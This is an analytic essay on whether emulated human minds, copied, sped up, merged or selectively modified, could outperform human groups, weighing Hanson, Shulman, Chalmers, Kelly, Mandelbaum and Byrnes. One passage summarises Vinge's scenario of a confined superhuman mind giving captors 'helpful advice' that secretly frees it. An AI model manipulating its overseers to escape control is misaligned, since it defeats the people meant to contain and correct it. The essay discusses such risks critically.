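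This holds only for work that the thinker can do without waiting for anything else, so "always" is too strong. In 1994 Hanson observed that computers would seem slower to a fast upload, and so less useful. At twelve times natural speed, a calculation that runs for eight hours overnight would feel like a four-day wait, and a cell culture that takes three weeks to grow would feel like more than eight months. Fast minds would also have to live near one another to converse naturally. Hanson calculates that ems running at a thousand times human speed would need to be within 15 kilometres of each other, because over longer distances the signals would take longer than an em's reaction time.

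Speed and numbers are to some extent interchangeable. Hanson thinks the cost of running an em would be roughly proportional to its speed, over a range from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. One copy at twelve times natural speed would then cost as much per month as twelve copies at natural speed. The fast copy is better when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof. Twelve slower copies are just as good when the work divides into separate parts, and better when most of it consists of waiting for experiments. (How fast the hardware could really run, and at what price, is a separate question.)

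Hanson expects an em economy to double in size every few weeks, mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. His forecast depends much more on the number of minds than on how fast each one thinks, and he lists the idea that speed would greatly increase growth among the common "growth myths".

### A polymath in one head

Some problems require expert knowledge of several fields, and people don't live long enough to master many. If a project needs ten fields and each takes a gifted person eight years to learn, one person would need eighty years to learn them all.

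One copy could study the fields in turn, which would take 80 subjective years, or six years and eight months of real time at twelve times natural speed. With all the knowledge in one mind, a problem in the tenth field could remind the copy of something from the second, without specialists having to explain their fields to each other.

The main limit Hanson admits is that minds may deteriorate with experience. In 1994 he suggested that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, uploads might go mad in some unknown way or gradually lose the ability to learn. By 2016 he expected uploads to become uncompetitive with younger ones within a few subjective centuries. He compares brains to other complex systems, which become less flexible after adapting to one environment and then adapt less easily to another. At a thousand times human speed, three subjective centuries would pass in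 less than four months.

Nobody can check this estimate, because no human brain has lived much beyond 120 years. Old people find it harder to learn, but their cells and blood vessels are also ageing, and an emulation could leave that out. Some of the loss may come from a lifetime of learning, and a faithful copy would inherit that part. If the original was 40 when scanned, our polymath would finish its studies at a mental age of 120, which is within Hanson's limit but about as old as any human has been. Restoring an earlier backup would make it younger but erase everything it had studied since.

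### A team of copies

Alternatively, the project could make ten copies and have each study one field. At twelve times natural speed, all ten would finish in eight months. One copy at 120 times natural speed could study all ten fields in the same time and, if Hanson is right about costs, would cost no more per month. The advantages of using ten copies are that each uses up only eight years of its useful life and none needs such fast hardware.

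The ten would still have to work together. Human experts in different fields often cooperate badly because they compete for credit, distrust one another or want different things. Shulman explains why a group of copies might have less trouble with motives, though he doesn't discuss copies with different specialities. He calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. All copies of one saved state start with the same loyalties. Examiners could test these loyalties exhaustively, by staging situations and inspecting the software, and then make as many copies as they liked. The copies' values would ordinarily drift apart as they had different experiences, but members of a superorganism would prevent this by consenting to deletion after a limited time.

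Shulman expected such groups to win in an unregulated market. If wages fall to roughly the price of computing, even a modest advantage in productivity lets one lineage outbid the others for hardware. He thought states made up of superorganisms could have a more frightening advantage in war. A surprise attack that destroyed an enemy completely but led to retaliation killing 90% of the attacker's inhabitants would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism could rebuild its numbers on new hardware and treat the loss as no worse than its everyday deletions. He also thought copies with stable values could police a treaty or a constitution more reliably than any human institution, or maintain a permanent tyranny.

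Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He pointed out that living things and human organisations share values closely on small scales, as in a single brain or a firm, but much less on large ones, and that people with the same values can still coordinate badly. He also argued that property, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains Shulman described without special loyalty, since a mind could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

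His objection about specialisation is the most relevant to our team. If one central em allows only brief copies of itself, no copy stays at a task long enough to adapt to it, and innovation suffers. If copies do stay and adapt, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the specialist. Their values would also have plenty of time to diverge during eight years of separate study, which Shulman wanted to prevent by deleting copies. A compromise based on his snapshots might work. Each copy would study for eight years, then have its loyalties tested again and be saved, and from then on only short-lived copies of the trained specialist would be used. But the specialists would then never learn from working with one another.

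Ten copies of one person would also share that person's blind spots. In 1994 Hanson conceded that a large family of copies might be at a disadvantage in creative trades because its members think alike, though he guessed that copies would try hard to differ. In his later book he expects successful work teams to combine different sources of information and styles of thinking. A research team copied from ten outstanding people may therefore be better than ten copies of the best one. Its members would trust one another less than copies of one person would, but they could still save, copy and speed up the whole team.

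### Joining minds directly

Even a perfectly loyal team can miss ideas that depend on knowledge split between its members. Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist and a physicist. Suppose a phenomenon in economics resembles one in physics, but only someone with deep knowledge of both fields would notice. The two experts could find the resemblance by explaining their subjects to each other at length, but they would first have to know which part was worth explaining. A polymath who knew both fields wouldn't have this problem. Sotala and Valpola wanted to give two existing experts the same advantage by connecting their brains.

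Sotala and Valpola call two minds joined into one a coalesced mind. Engineers would connect two brains with links like those within each brain, until anything one mind could consciously recall was available to the other. The model for this is the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million fibres that joins the two halves of a human brain. When surgeons cut it, each half seems to have its own knowledge, preferences and attention. Sotala and Valpola expected connecting two whole brains to have the reverse effect, producing one mind with the knowledge of both.

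Joining two living brains would probably take millions of connections. The implants described in "Coalescing Minds" (2012) had around a hundred electrodes at most, but Sotala and Valpola thought engineers could close the gap by improving existing techniques. They were more concerned that two brains joined directly would probably share a single focus of conscious attention, so the two people could no longer think about different things at once. To avoid this, they proposed an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain that would gradually become part of a person's thinking. Two people could then link their exocortices and share what they knew, while each kept a separate train of thought. Joining emulations would require no surgery. If one computer runs emulations of both Albert's brain and Bob's, connecting one of Albert's neurons to one of Bob's might be no different from connecting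 two of Albert's.

The argument that a brain and an exocortex would work as a single mind relies on a theory of attention called biased competition. Each area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, works mainly on its own inputs, which often allow several interpretations. Other areas send signals favouring the interpretation that agrees with their own, and the one with the most support wins. As a result, most of the cortex processes the same object at the same time. An exocortex that followed the same rule and had enough connections to affect the outcome would take part in this competition.

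They cited several kinds of evidence that cortex can learn to use unfamiliar signals. When experimenters rerouted fibres from the eyes of young animals to the area that normally handles sound, that area developed visual representations. Adults who receive visual information as a pattern of touch on the tongue gradually begin to experience it as seeing. Mice born with an added gene for a light-sensitive pigment learn to distinguish more colours. Rats with implants have learned to adjust the signals from their motor cortex using feedback delivered to their visual cortex. The brain also gradually transfers long-term memories from the hippocampus, where they first form, to the cortex. In some animals that sleep with half the brain at a time, the sleeping half seems to learn what happened only after both halves have been awake together.

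This evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Sotala and Valpola need. It shows that one brain can learn to use a new, usually fairly simple source of information, and that parts of one brain can exchange memories. But the two halves of a brain have been connected since before birth, whereas an economist's brain and a physicist's would first be connected in adulthood. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that the cortex loses much of its flexibility as it matures.

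The deeper difficulty is that two brains encode knowledge differently. Activity that represents entropy in the physicist's cortex would at first be noise to the economist's. Sotala and Valpola accepted this. Because cortex has to learn what signals from another area mean from what usually occurs alongside them, they expected a brain and an exocortex to need at least days to grow together, and more likely months or years. A standard interface might help later. It would take a long time to learn, like a language, but two strangers who had both learned it could use it immediately.

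Copies of the same person would be easier to link than copies of different people. Hanson suggests that ems could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity. Immediately after copying, every neuron in one mind has a counterpart in the other. But once the copies have spent eight years on different subjects, their childhood memories may still match fairly well, while the new expertise that the project needs them to share probably won't.

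Joining minds could also change what they want. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that merge because both want to promote communism, then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. The two may then want to separate. Nobody knows whether they could do so without damage, or whether knowledge can pass from one mind to another without bringing values and goals along.

It isn't clear that engineers could do any of this without a theory of how brains work. In 1994 Hanson expected copies to be merged after the upload era, once people had learned enough about the brain's high-level organisation to modify it substantially. Sotala and Valpola were more optimistic because they expected the brains to learn to do most of the translation themselves. But someone would still have to decide which areas to connect and how strongly. They also assume that cortex uses much the same algorithm everywhere,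 which they list as an open question. Of the three kinds of polymath, the joined mind would have the greatest advantage over human teams, but understanding the brain's components would help least in building it.

### Improving copies by trial and selection

These methods all multiply or combine existing human abilities, but Shulman also described a way to improve the abilities themselves without understanding them. Experimenters would make thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, teach each by a different method, and test the results. They would use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. They could do the same with changes to the emulation software that imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or different genes. Shulman expected most such changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more capable, and these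 gains could add up over repeated rounds.

The method has a great advantage over experiments on people because every copy starts in exactly the same state. If two copies perform differently after different lessons, the lessons are almost certainly the reason, whereas two pupils may have differed beforehand. Hanson also noted in 1994 that rerunning experiments from identical starting points would make even crude methods of modification powerful. He was writing about changing an upload's values, which he said he did not advocate.

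Luck would still mislead the experimenters, because the copy with the best score among a million would probably be both good and lucky. They could check by restarting that copy from its saved state and giving it new problems, but good tests are expensive. An hour is enough to measure mental arithmetic, but the ability to do original research may take years to show. If 1,000 copies each work for one subjective year, a single generation uses 1,000 subjective years of running time, and running the copies faster won't reduce the total cost if the cost per hour rises in proportion to speed.

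Nobody knows how much improvement is possible. Hanson expects only a limited set of useful "tweaks", because people will still understand too little about the brain to reorganise it. In his reply to Shulman, he argued that evolution had long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams, so shaping them further that way would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. The same argument may apply to intelligence, though less strongly, because evolution had to keep the brain small enough for birth and limit how much energy it used, and software has neither constraint.

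If the method worked well, it might produce what Bostrom calls a quality superintelligence, a mind at least as fast as a human one and much better at thinking. But each round keeps the changes that raised the score and any others that came with them. A copy that gets better at mathematics may also become less honest or less fond of its children, and a mathematics test wouldn't reveal this. After a hundred rounds, the result might have little in common with the exceptional person the project set out to copy.

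Shulman thought competition would make this danger worse. When a small gain in productivity lets a lineage expand enormously, and those that fall behind cannot pay for hardware, cautious lineages lose out to those that accept a higher risk of insanity or altered values. He warned that over time this could produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered "utterly devoid of value". He advised selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations carefully, in the hope that they would cooperate to restrain the competition.

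## The case that more and faster human thought is not higher intelligence

Suppose engineers copy a brilliant physicist a thousand times and run each copy at five times human speed. A sceptic can grant this and still reject premise 4, the claim that the copies would outperform any human being and any human group. The copies would produce a great deal of human thought, but some problems may need a better kind of thought.

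In 1993 Vinge raised the doubt that faster thought amounts to higher intelligence, asking whether a thousand years of a speeded-up dog's life would add up to any human insight. He plainly expected the answer to be no. The history of real dogs supports him, since many millions of them have lived beside people for more than ten thousand years and none has learned to do arithmetic.

Vinge still thought speed mattered, though. He mentions the dog while discussing whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set them free. He expected such a fast mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but at that speed three weeks would allow more than 57,000 years of thinking.

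He also remarked that the dog might do better if someone cleverly rewired its mind before speeding it up. The same may be true of people, but rewiring a human mind would take either an understanding of how it works, which copying was supposed to make unnecessary, or a lot of the trial and selection that Shulman described.

The comparison with dogs understates what people can achieve with more time and greater numbers, because each human generation can build on the last one's work. A dog can't write anything down, so each dog starts more or less where its mother started. Humans lived for most of their history without writing or mathematics, then produced calculus and relativity with much the same brains. But there may still be a limit to what more time and more people can achieve. Someone who can hold only a few ideas in mind at once can check a long proof line by line, but may never notice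 a pattern that shows only when fifty ideas are in view together. Nobody knows how many important problems depend on noticing such patterns, because people can't list the insights they are unable to have.

### Methods that can be extended

Chalmers (2010) developed a similar doubt into an argument in *The Singularity*. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that getting from AI to AI+ depends on whether the method that produced the AI is extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems.

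Machine learning looks extendible, because engineers who reach human level with one learning algorithm can then improve the algorithm or train it for longer. Ordinary reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, isn't obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers pointed out, better sex wouldn't make our babies geniuses. He thought emulation had the same problem. Engineers can improve a poor emulation of a physicist by correcting its errors, but greater accuracy doesn't make it cleverer than the physicist herself.

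His published paper is more favorable to emulation than the Foresight Institute's account of his 2009 talk. He writes that emulation won't be enough "on its own", but lists ways it could help. Emulated people on faster hardware or in large clusters might create AI+ much sooner than we could. Engineers might also modify the emulations to make them more intelligent, or learn enough from them about thinking to build something better.

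Chalmers also assumed that speed and intelligence are separate, so a mind that merely runs faster doesn't count as more intelligent. On that assumption, a fast emulation can't be AI+, whatever it achieves. The argument therefore shows that emulation doesn't by itself lead to what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence. It leaves open whether a thousand fast physicists would outperform every human group, as premise 4 claims.

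In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers granted that even if human thinking were close to the best possible, speed and numbers alone "might produce a system very close to AI++". He thought that a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years would exceed us at least as much as we exceed a dog, even if not as much as we exceed a mouse. He also agreed with the AI researcher Marcus Hutter that the border between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, and suggested that which improvements count as "intelligence" may be a matter of stipulation.

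The example is extreme, because fitting five years into a second requires thinking about 158 million times as fast as a human. Hanson's typical em runs at a thousand times human speed and would need almost two days. Most of the people on the Manhattan Project were also building and running the factories that produced uranium and plutonium. A mind that had all the physicists' ideas in one second would still have had to wait for those factories.

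### Societies as an existence proof

On the Foresight Institute's website, J. Storrs Hall responded to Chalmers's talk. He wrote that Chalmers's dismissal of emulation seemed to leave no actual case to show that superintelligence is possible. Hall proposed human society as such a case. He suggested putting a thousand emulated brains in a box, giving them whatever means of communication they needed and running them as fast as possible. Their makers could experiment with different forms of organisation, and let the minds have children and teach them. He noted that the scientific community's knowledge had grown exponentially for 500 years, and asked on what grounds anyone could deny that the box was a superintelligence.

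Hall is right that groups can do things no individual can, such as design and build an airliner. But the rest of humanity is a much larger society. A thousand copies at five times human speed do as much thinking as 5,000 people, which is roughly the research staff of one big company, while the world has several million researchers. To count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, the box would have to outperform all existing human groups by a wide margin. That claim becomes much easier to believe if the copies run at a thousand times human speed, because they would then do the thinking of a million people.

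Hanson's commentary on Chalmers offers some support for Hall. Hanson argued that culture and economic growth already raise the intelligence of whole communities, and that over the last 100,000 years they had raised it about as much as the step from mouse to human. Chalmers accepted this but replied that such growth was far too slow to produce another step of that size within centuries. A society of emulations running at a thousand times human speed would live through 100,000 years in a century. That wouldn't guarantee the same growth, because early humans were also spreading across continents and learning from what they found there, while emulations confined to a computer could learn only from one another and from whatever reached them from outside.

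### Thinking and finding out

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks believers in superintelligence overlook this dependence on the outside world. His 2008 essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, is named for the belief that a sufficiently clever mind can solve problems just by thinking about them. He argued that nobody will discover how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Someone has to do experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

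In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kelly considered whether researchers could avoid slow experiments on real cells by using a fast computer model. He replied that a model runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, so researchers have to test it against real cells at the speed of real cells. This is largely right, though it proves less than he wanted. An emulation running at five times human speed also leaves things out, and it will still think well if the missing details don't matter. Researchers can likewise rely on a fast model of a cell once they have found out which details matter, though finding that out is the slow part of the work.

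*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly's first essay, lists four ways to speed up experimental science. Researchers can run each experiment faster, run it more efficiently, run many at the same time, and choose better experiments. Drug companies, for example, have robots that test large numbers of chemicals at once. Running experiments at the same time works well when each one is short, but even a trial with a million patients can't show next week whether a drug prevents dementia ten years from now. Choosing better experiments may help more, and a better thinker would have an advantage there because she might learn from ten experiments what a worse one would learn from a thousand.

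The same essay offers historical evidence that progress is often held up by the lack of an idea rather than a lack of data. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but apparently nobody flew one until 1783. People had lenses some 2,700 years ago but took more than two thousand years to make a microscope that could reveal cells. These examples count against Kelly, but they also count against Hall. Millions of people watched smoke rise for thousands of years without thinking of the balloon, so the missing ingredient can't have been the quantity of human thought.

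Its example from the Second World War is weaker. It claims that radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all appeared within six years, and guesses that innovation ran at three to four times its earlier rate. But Britain had working radar before the war, and the first jet aircraft flew a few days before it began. The rest of the acceleration took enormous factories and budgets as well as clever people.

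Fast minds also need feedback to become good at their work, and in some fields it comes only as events unfold. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on how people acquire expertise, and emphasises that people who practise without feedback tend to repeat the same mistakes. It reports a survey by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that weather forecasters, test pilots, chess masters and mathematicians perform well, while intelligence analysts, court judges and stockbrokers do not. Forecasters soon learn whether it rained, but an analyst may never learn whether his judgment was correct. An emulated chess player could fit decades of practice into a month by playing other emulations, but an emulated analyst would still have to wait for events to test his judgments.

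The same paper concludes that superhuman ability remains possible despite the limits of prediction. Its evidence includes a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs, the "superforecasters", predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants did 100 days ahead. The superforecasters were ordinary people who thought carefully, which suggests that there is a lot to gain from copying the right people, even if nobody can make them more than human.

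Kelly's objection that intelligence isn't a single dimension is more fundamental. He argued in 2017 that "smarter than humans" means nothing, because nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Chalmers had already answered this objection by restating his argument in terms of particular abilities, such as programming or doing science, without assuming that they add up to a single quantity. Premise 4 can be restated in the same way. It hardly matters whether anyone calls the copies more intelligent if they prove more theorems and cure more diseases than any human group.

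### A thousand copies at five times the speed

A rough calculation shows how much waiting would cost them. Let each copy run at s times human speed, let there be n copies, and let p be the share of the thinking that they can divide among themselves. The rest has to happen in sequence. If one person at normal speed would need one unit of time to do all the thinking, the copies need ((1 − p) + p/n)/s. They therefore speed up the thinking by a factor of

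s / ((1 − p) + p/n).

Computer engineers use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program will run with extra processors. With s = 5, n = 1,000 and p = 0.9, the denominator is 0.1 + 0.0009, and the gain is about 50. The copies have 5,000 times the thinking capacity of one person but finish the work only about 50 times as fast, because a tenth of it can't be divided among them.

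Now suppose the work is a ten-year research project, and that two of the ten years go on waiting for cell cultures to grow or equipment to arrive. The copies reduce the eight years of thinking to about two months, but they still wait two years. The whole project takes two years and two months, so it runs only about 4.6 times as fast as before. Most of the copies make almost no difference:

| Copies, each at five times human speed | Gain in thinking | Gain for the whole project |
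|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 26 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 46 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 4.6 |

No amount of extra thinking could raise the last column above 5 while the two years of waiting remain. If the copies chose their experiments so well that they needed only one year of waiting, the gain would rise to 8.6. That would add far more than the last 990 copies do, which is a reason to favour picking an outstanding experimenter over simply making more copies of her.

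Premise 4 also compares the copies with human groups, but the figures above compare them with one person. A thousand equally good human researchers working at normal speed would finish the same project 3.6 times as fast as one of them alone. The emulations would finish it 4.6 times as fast, which is better but hardly on a different level. This comparison assumes that a thousand equally good people exist, and if the original were truly exceptional, they wouldn't.

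Kelly's objection has little force in mathematics or software. Mathematics is the best case for the copies because it needs hardly any experiments. A mathematician can check a proof by thinking or by running a proof-checking program. If the copies never had to wait for results, they would do ten years of work in about ten and a half weeks, five times as fast as the thousand humans. Software is nearly as good a case, because programmers can test most of what they write on their own computers.

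The calculation's other assumptions favour the copies. It assumes that they divide the work perfectly and lose no time explaining results to one another. It also assumes that a thousand copies of a person will solve a problem that takes that person ten years, which may be false if the person was taking the wrong approach.

### A thousand copies of one mistake

Albert Einstein never accepted that quantum mechanics was a complete theory, and he spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism that didn't work out. If someone had made a thousand copies of him in 1930, most of them would probably have spent those years the same way, because they would have started with the same memories, the same taste in theories and the same sense of which questions were worth asking. Giving them different assignments would have changed what they knew more than what struck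 them as obvious.

Statistics can quantify the loss. Suppose a group averages its members' estimates of some quantity, each member's error is typically the same size, and any two members' errors have a correlation of r. The average of n estimates is then as accurate as the average from 1/(r + (1 − r)/n) people whose errors are independent. This formula has the same form as the one for dividing up work. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand copies are as accurate as about ten independent people, and with a correlation of 0.5, they are as accurate as about two. Nobody knows what r would be for emulations, but it would surely be higher for copies that started from the same saved state than for a thousand strangers.

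In the forecasting tournament, the organisers combined the predictions of many different people, and their best method put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 86% of its daily forecasts. Combining forecasts helps when people's errors offset each other, so a thousand copies of the best forecaster would gain much less from it.

Lu Hong and Scott Page published the best-known theoretical result on diversity in 2004. In their computer model, each searcher had a few fixed ways of looking for the highest number on a long list, and when one searcher got stuck, the next continued from the same place. Groups picked at random often did better than groups of the best individual searchers, because the best tended to search in similar ways and get stuck in the same places. In the extreme case, a group of identical searchers does no better than one alone. The mathematician Abigail Thompson later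 argued that we can learn little about real groups of people from the result, and the model is certainly very different from a laboratory. But its explanation of why similar minds get stuck in the same places doesn't depend on the details of the list.

When a reader asked Hall how many minds his box would need, he gave no number, but guessed that a wide range of temperaments and particular talents would matter more than high IQs. However, copying a hundred different people would require a hundred scans, and the ninety-ninth person on the list would be less exceptional than the first.

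### Diminishing returns, and evidence from programmers

As the number of researchers grows, each may also find less. Chalmers considered such diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle to ever-rising machine intelligence. He imagined a machine 10% more intelligent than its makers that could design a successor only 5% better than itself, which could then manage only a 2.5% improvement, and so on. The total improvement would never exceed about 21%, however many generations followed. He doubted that returns would diminish this way, arguing without data that small differences in ability can have large effects. For example, an average person in Alan Turing's place would not have designed a computer.

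The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at a roughly constant pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. A laboratory that made 18 copies of its chip designer over those decades would only have kept improving at the same pace. Adding all the copies at once would still have produced some advances sooner, so the finding suggests that copies would help, but less than in proportion to their number.

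Programmers who use AI tools are a more recent test of what happens when one kind of mental work suddenly becomes much easier. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that carry out a whole task unsupervised. Developers who had adopted all of them wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more "commits" (saved bundles of related changes). They worked on 50% more projects but released only 30% more software.

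Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking numbers to the stages that people still have to do, such as reviewing the code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. At that elasticity, in a single stage where the two start with equal weight, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only about 26%. They also found that the number of new apps in four large online marketplaces rose, but total use of those apps in the first three months after launch did not.

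We can't infer from their figures how productive emulations would be. The researchers warn that the results may not extend beyond software, and they could judge its quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. More importantly, the slow stages were slow because ordinary people were doing them. An emulated colleague running at the same speed could review an emulated programmer's code, and an emulated manager could decide whether to release it, so much of this bottleneck would disappear.

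The marketplaces are harder to bypass. Even in software, supposedly the field where the outside world slows thinking least, someone has to try the product to find out whether it is useful. A company of emulations might write, review and release a program in an afternoon, then wait weeks for its human customers to report what was wrong with it.

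## The case that a brain must be understood before it can be copied

Every plan for multiplying an exceptional physicist assumes that engineers can first make one working copy of her. According to Premise 1, they can do this by understanding the brain's components. Some critics reply that a map of the brain's wiring leaves out a great deal, and that filling in the rest would take most of the effort that copying was supposed to save. Others think engineers who don't know what a part of the brain is for won't know what to record about it or be able to repair it when the copy goes wrong.

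### The same wiring, a different state of mind

An anaesthetist can put a mathematician to sleep in under a minute. The mathematician's connectome, the map of connections between her neurons, would look much the same just before the injection and just after it, so no one could tell from it whether she was proving a theorem or unconscious.

Mandelbaum relies on facts of this kind in *Everything and More*, his article in *The Journal of Philosophy*. For the sake of argument, he accepts that the mind is physical and that a computer can calculate whatever neurons do. He then asks whether a person's connectome would be enough to reproduce her intelligence and personality. A typical connectome omits even the electrical connections between neurons. It also omits hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs, and neuromodulators such as serotonin, dopamine, histamine and many neuropeptides (small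 protein-like molecules that neurons release as signals). Neuromodulators can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, silence a whole circuit, or change the timing of a movement. In *C. elegans*, they act on every neuron and synapse. Mandelbaum quotes the connectome researchers Joshua Morgan and Jeff Lichtman, who accept that drugs can quickly bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably without changing the connectome.

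Hanson replied, fairly, that hardly anyone ever expected the wiring to be enough. But Mandelbaum is mainly concerned with what follows from admitting this. Emulation appeals to its supporters because it seems to let engineers copy a brain without knowing how the whole thing works. If the properties that matter lie below the level of the neuron, in its receptors and signalling chemicals, engineers have to learn about those and record them too. The lower the level, the more they must know and scan, and the less work emulation saves. Mandelbaum thinks the project would be hopeless even in the medium to long term if a copy had to match its original molecule for molecule.

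Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that lower levels require less understanding concerns a different kind of knowledge from Mandelbaum's warning, though the two seem to contradict each other. At the lowest level, a few laws of physics cover every atom. At the level of proteins and neurotransmitters, biologists have to find out what each of thousands of molecules does in each type of cell. The experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop mostly expected emulation to need a level of detail between spiking neurons and neurotransmitter concentrations. Mandelbaum's warning applies best to the lower end of that range and just below it, where engineers would have the most to catalogue.

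### Copies that want nothing

Mandelbaum also doubts that the copies would do any work. A billion extra minds will help with a problem only if someone has designed them to solve it or if they want to solve it. Supporters expect the copies to inherit their originals' ambitions, so nobody would have to design them for the task. But wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and the philosopher Ned Block defends a theory of consciousness on which only the right biological machinery can produce feelings. If that theory is true, a software copy may have no desires. Mandelbaum writes that "cognition without conation", or striving, "is just a spinning wheel connected to nothing". Many philosophers think that a creature without desires can't have beliefs either. The copies would then be giant calculators that nobody understood or knew how to control.

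He claims only that nobody has ruled out Block's theory. Even if the theory is true, the conclusion doesn't easily follow. Besides feeling a certain way, a desire makes a scientist go to the laboratory. An emulation that reproduced all the causes of her behaviour would do the same work whether or not it felt anything.

A stronger, more practical version of the objection doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. Geneticists have bred mice whose dopamine neurons can't make dopamine. The mice barely move, and they stop eating and starve within weeks unless they get a drug that replaces the dopamine. An emulation that left out dopamine, or got its effects wrong, might know a great deal of physics but never start a calculation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that today's brain models still largely omit neuromodulation.

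Mandelbaum is less persuaded by the objection that a copy would need a body. Some philosophers hold that moving and sensing are part of thinking, or that a person's phone is part of her mind, so a brain by itself wouldn't think. He replies that this limits only the surroundings a copy would need, not the hardware. Anyone who could reproduce a whole working brain would find it far easier to add something like senses, muscles and a few objects to handle.

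He is probably right about eyes and hands. His evidence about hormones suggests the simulated body would also need glands, but engineers might not have to model them in detail. People who have lost their thyroid gland can live normally on one pill a day, evidently because their brains need the right amount of the hormone, wherever it comes from.

### Byrnes's examples

Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, compares two programs that might run an emulated brain. The first, which he associates with Hanson and davidad, is an enormous list in which each entry gives a neuron's number, some codes for its properties, and the neurons it connects to. Nobody could say what any entry contributes to thinking. The second, which he considers more realistic, looks like the code of a complicated machine-learning system. People can read its learning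 algorithms, and its variables have names such as "prediction error". The person's beliefs, memories and skills still come from a scan, as huge tables of numbers that nobody can interpret. Copying a physicist this way would therefore require understanding her brain's learning algorithms, but not the ideas she learned with them.

Both plans begin by mapping a human connectome and collecting as much other data as possible, which Byrnes expects to be the slow and expensive part. In the first plan, researchers would then measure how each type of neuron responds and assemble the copy. In the second, they would work out what the brain's circuits do, discover what the scan had missed, and go back to measure it. Byrnes wishes the first plan would work, because people couldn't easily turn a copy they didn't understand into something dangerous, whereas they could alter one they did understand in all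 sorts of ways.

While a young animal suckles, a group of neurons in its mother's hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, fires in a synchronised burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood, which makes the milk flow. Neither synapses nor electrical junctions linked these neurons, and the physiologist Gareth Leng and others took about twenty years to find out what synchronised them. The neurons release oxytocin from their dendrites, normally the receiving end of a cell, and it spreads through the surrounding fluid to their neighbours. The dendrites also release endocannabinoids, which resemble the active chemicals in cannabis. In 2008, Leng's group published a computer model that included both kinds of release and produced the bursts.

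Anyone who knew what the cells were for could instead have written a single rule that releases a pulse every few minutes during suckling. An emulated physicist wouldn't need this function, but the example shows how much harder the bottom-up method can be. Leng and his colleagues were studying unusually accessible neurons and knew exactly what behaviour they wanted to reproduce, whereas someone copying a brain without knowing what these cells did wouldn't notice that the bursts were missing.

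An animal that eats something unfamiliar and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food afterwards, so its brain must somehow connect the taste with the later sickness. In 2015, Adaikkan and Rosenblum described a likely mechanism in the insular cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that handles taste. A new taste starts two chemical processes in its neurons within 15 to 30 minutes. One lasts until about three hours after the taste and the other until about eight, and a nausea signal that arrives while they are still running can presumably interact with them.

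If a laboratory catalogued these neurons on the assumption that their responses depend only on the last few seconds, it could give two identical cells the same stimulus and get different results because one animal had eaten a new food at breakfast. Byrnes warns that the whole dataset might make no sense. He suspects that similar slow processes help with thinking, because a concept seems easier to use if you thought about it three hours ago than if you last thought about it yesterday. This part is a guess, since he remembered reading about a possible mechanism but couldn't find the paper.

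About thirty neurons control the muscles that grind and filter food in the stomach of a lobster or crab. Neuroscientists, including Eve Marder, have known the connections between these neurons for decades and have recorded and modelled the cells extensively. They still can't fully explain how the circuit produces its few rhythms. The same neuron can behave differently in different animals, and its composition changes over time. Byrnes took this example from a history of neuroscience and warned readers that he hadn't checked it, but published experiments support the main point. In 2004, Marder and two colleagues simulated about 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit, each with different settings. More than 400,000 produced a rhythm much like the animal's. A modeller could therefore find a circuit that produces the right rhythm without knowing whether it matches the lobster's.

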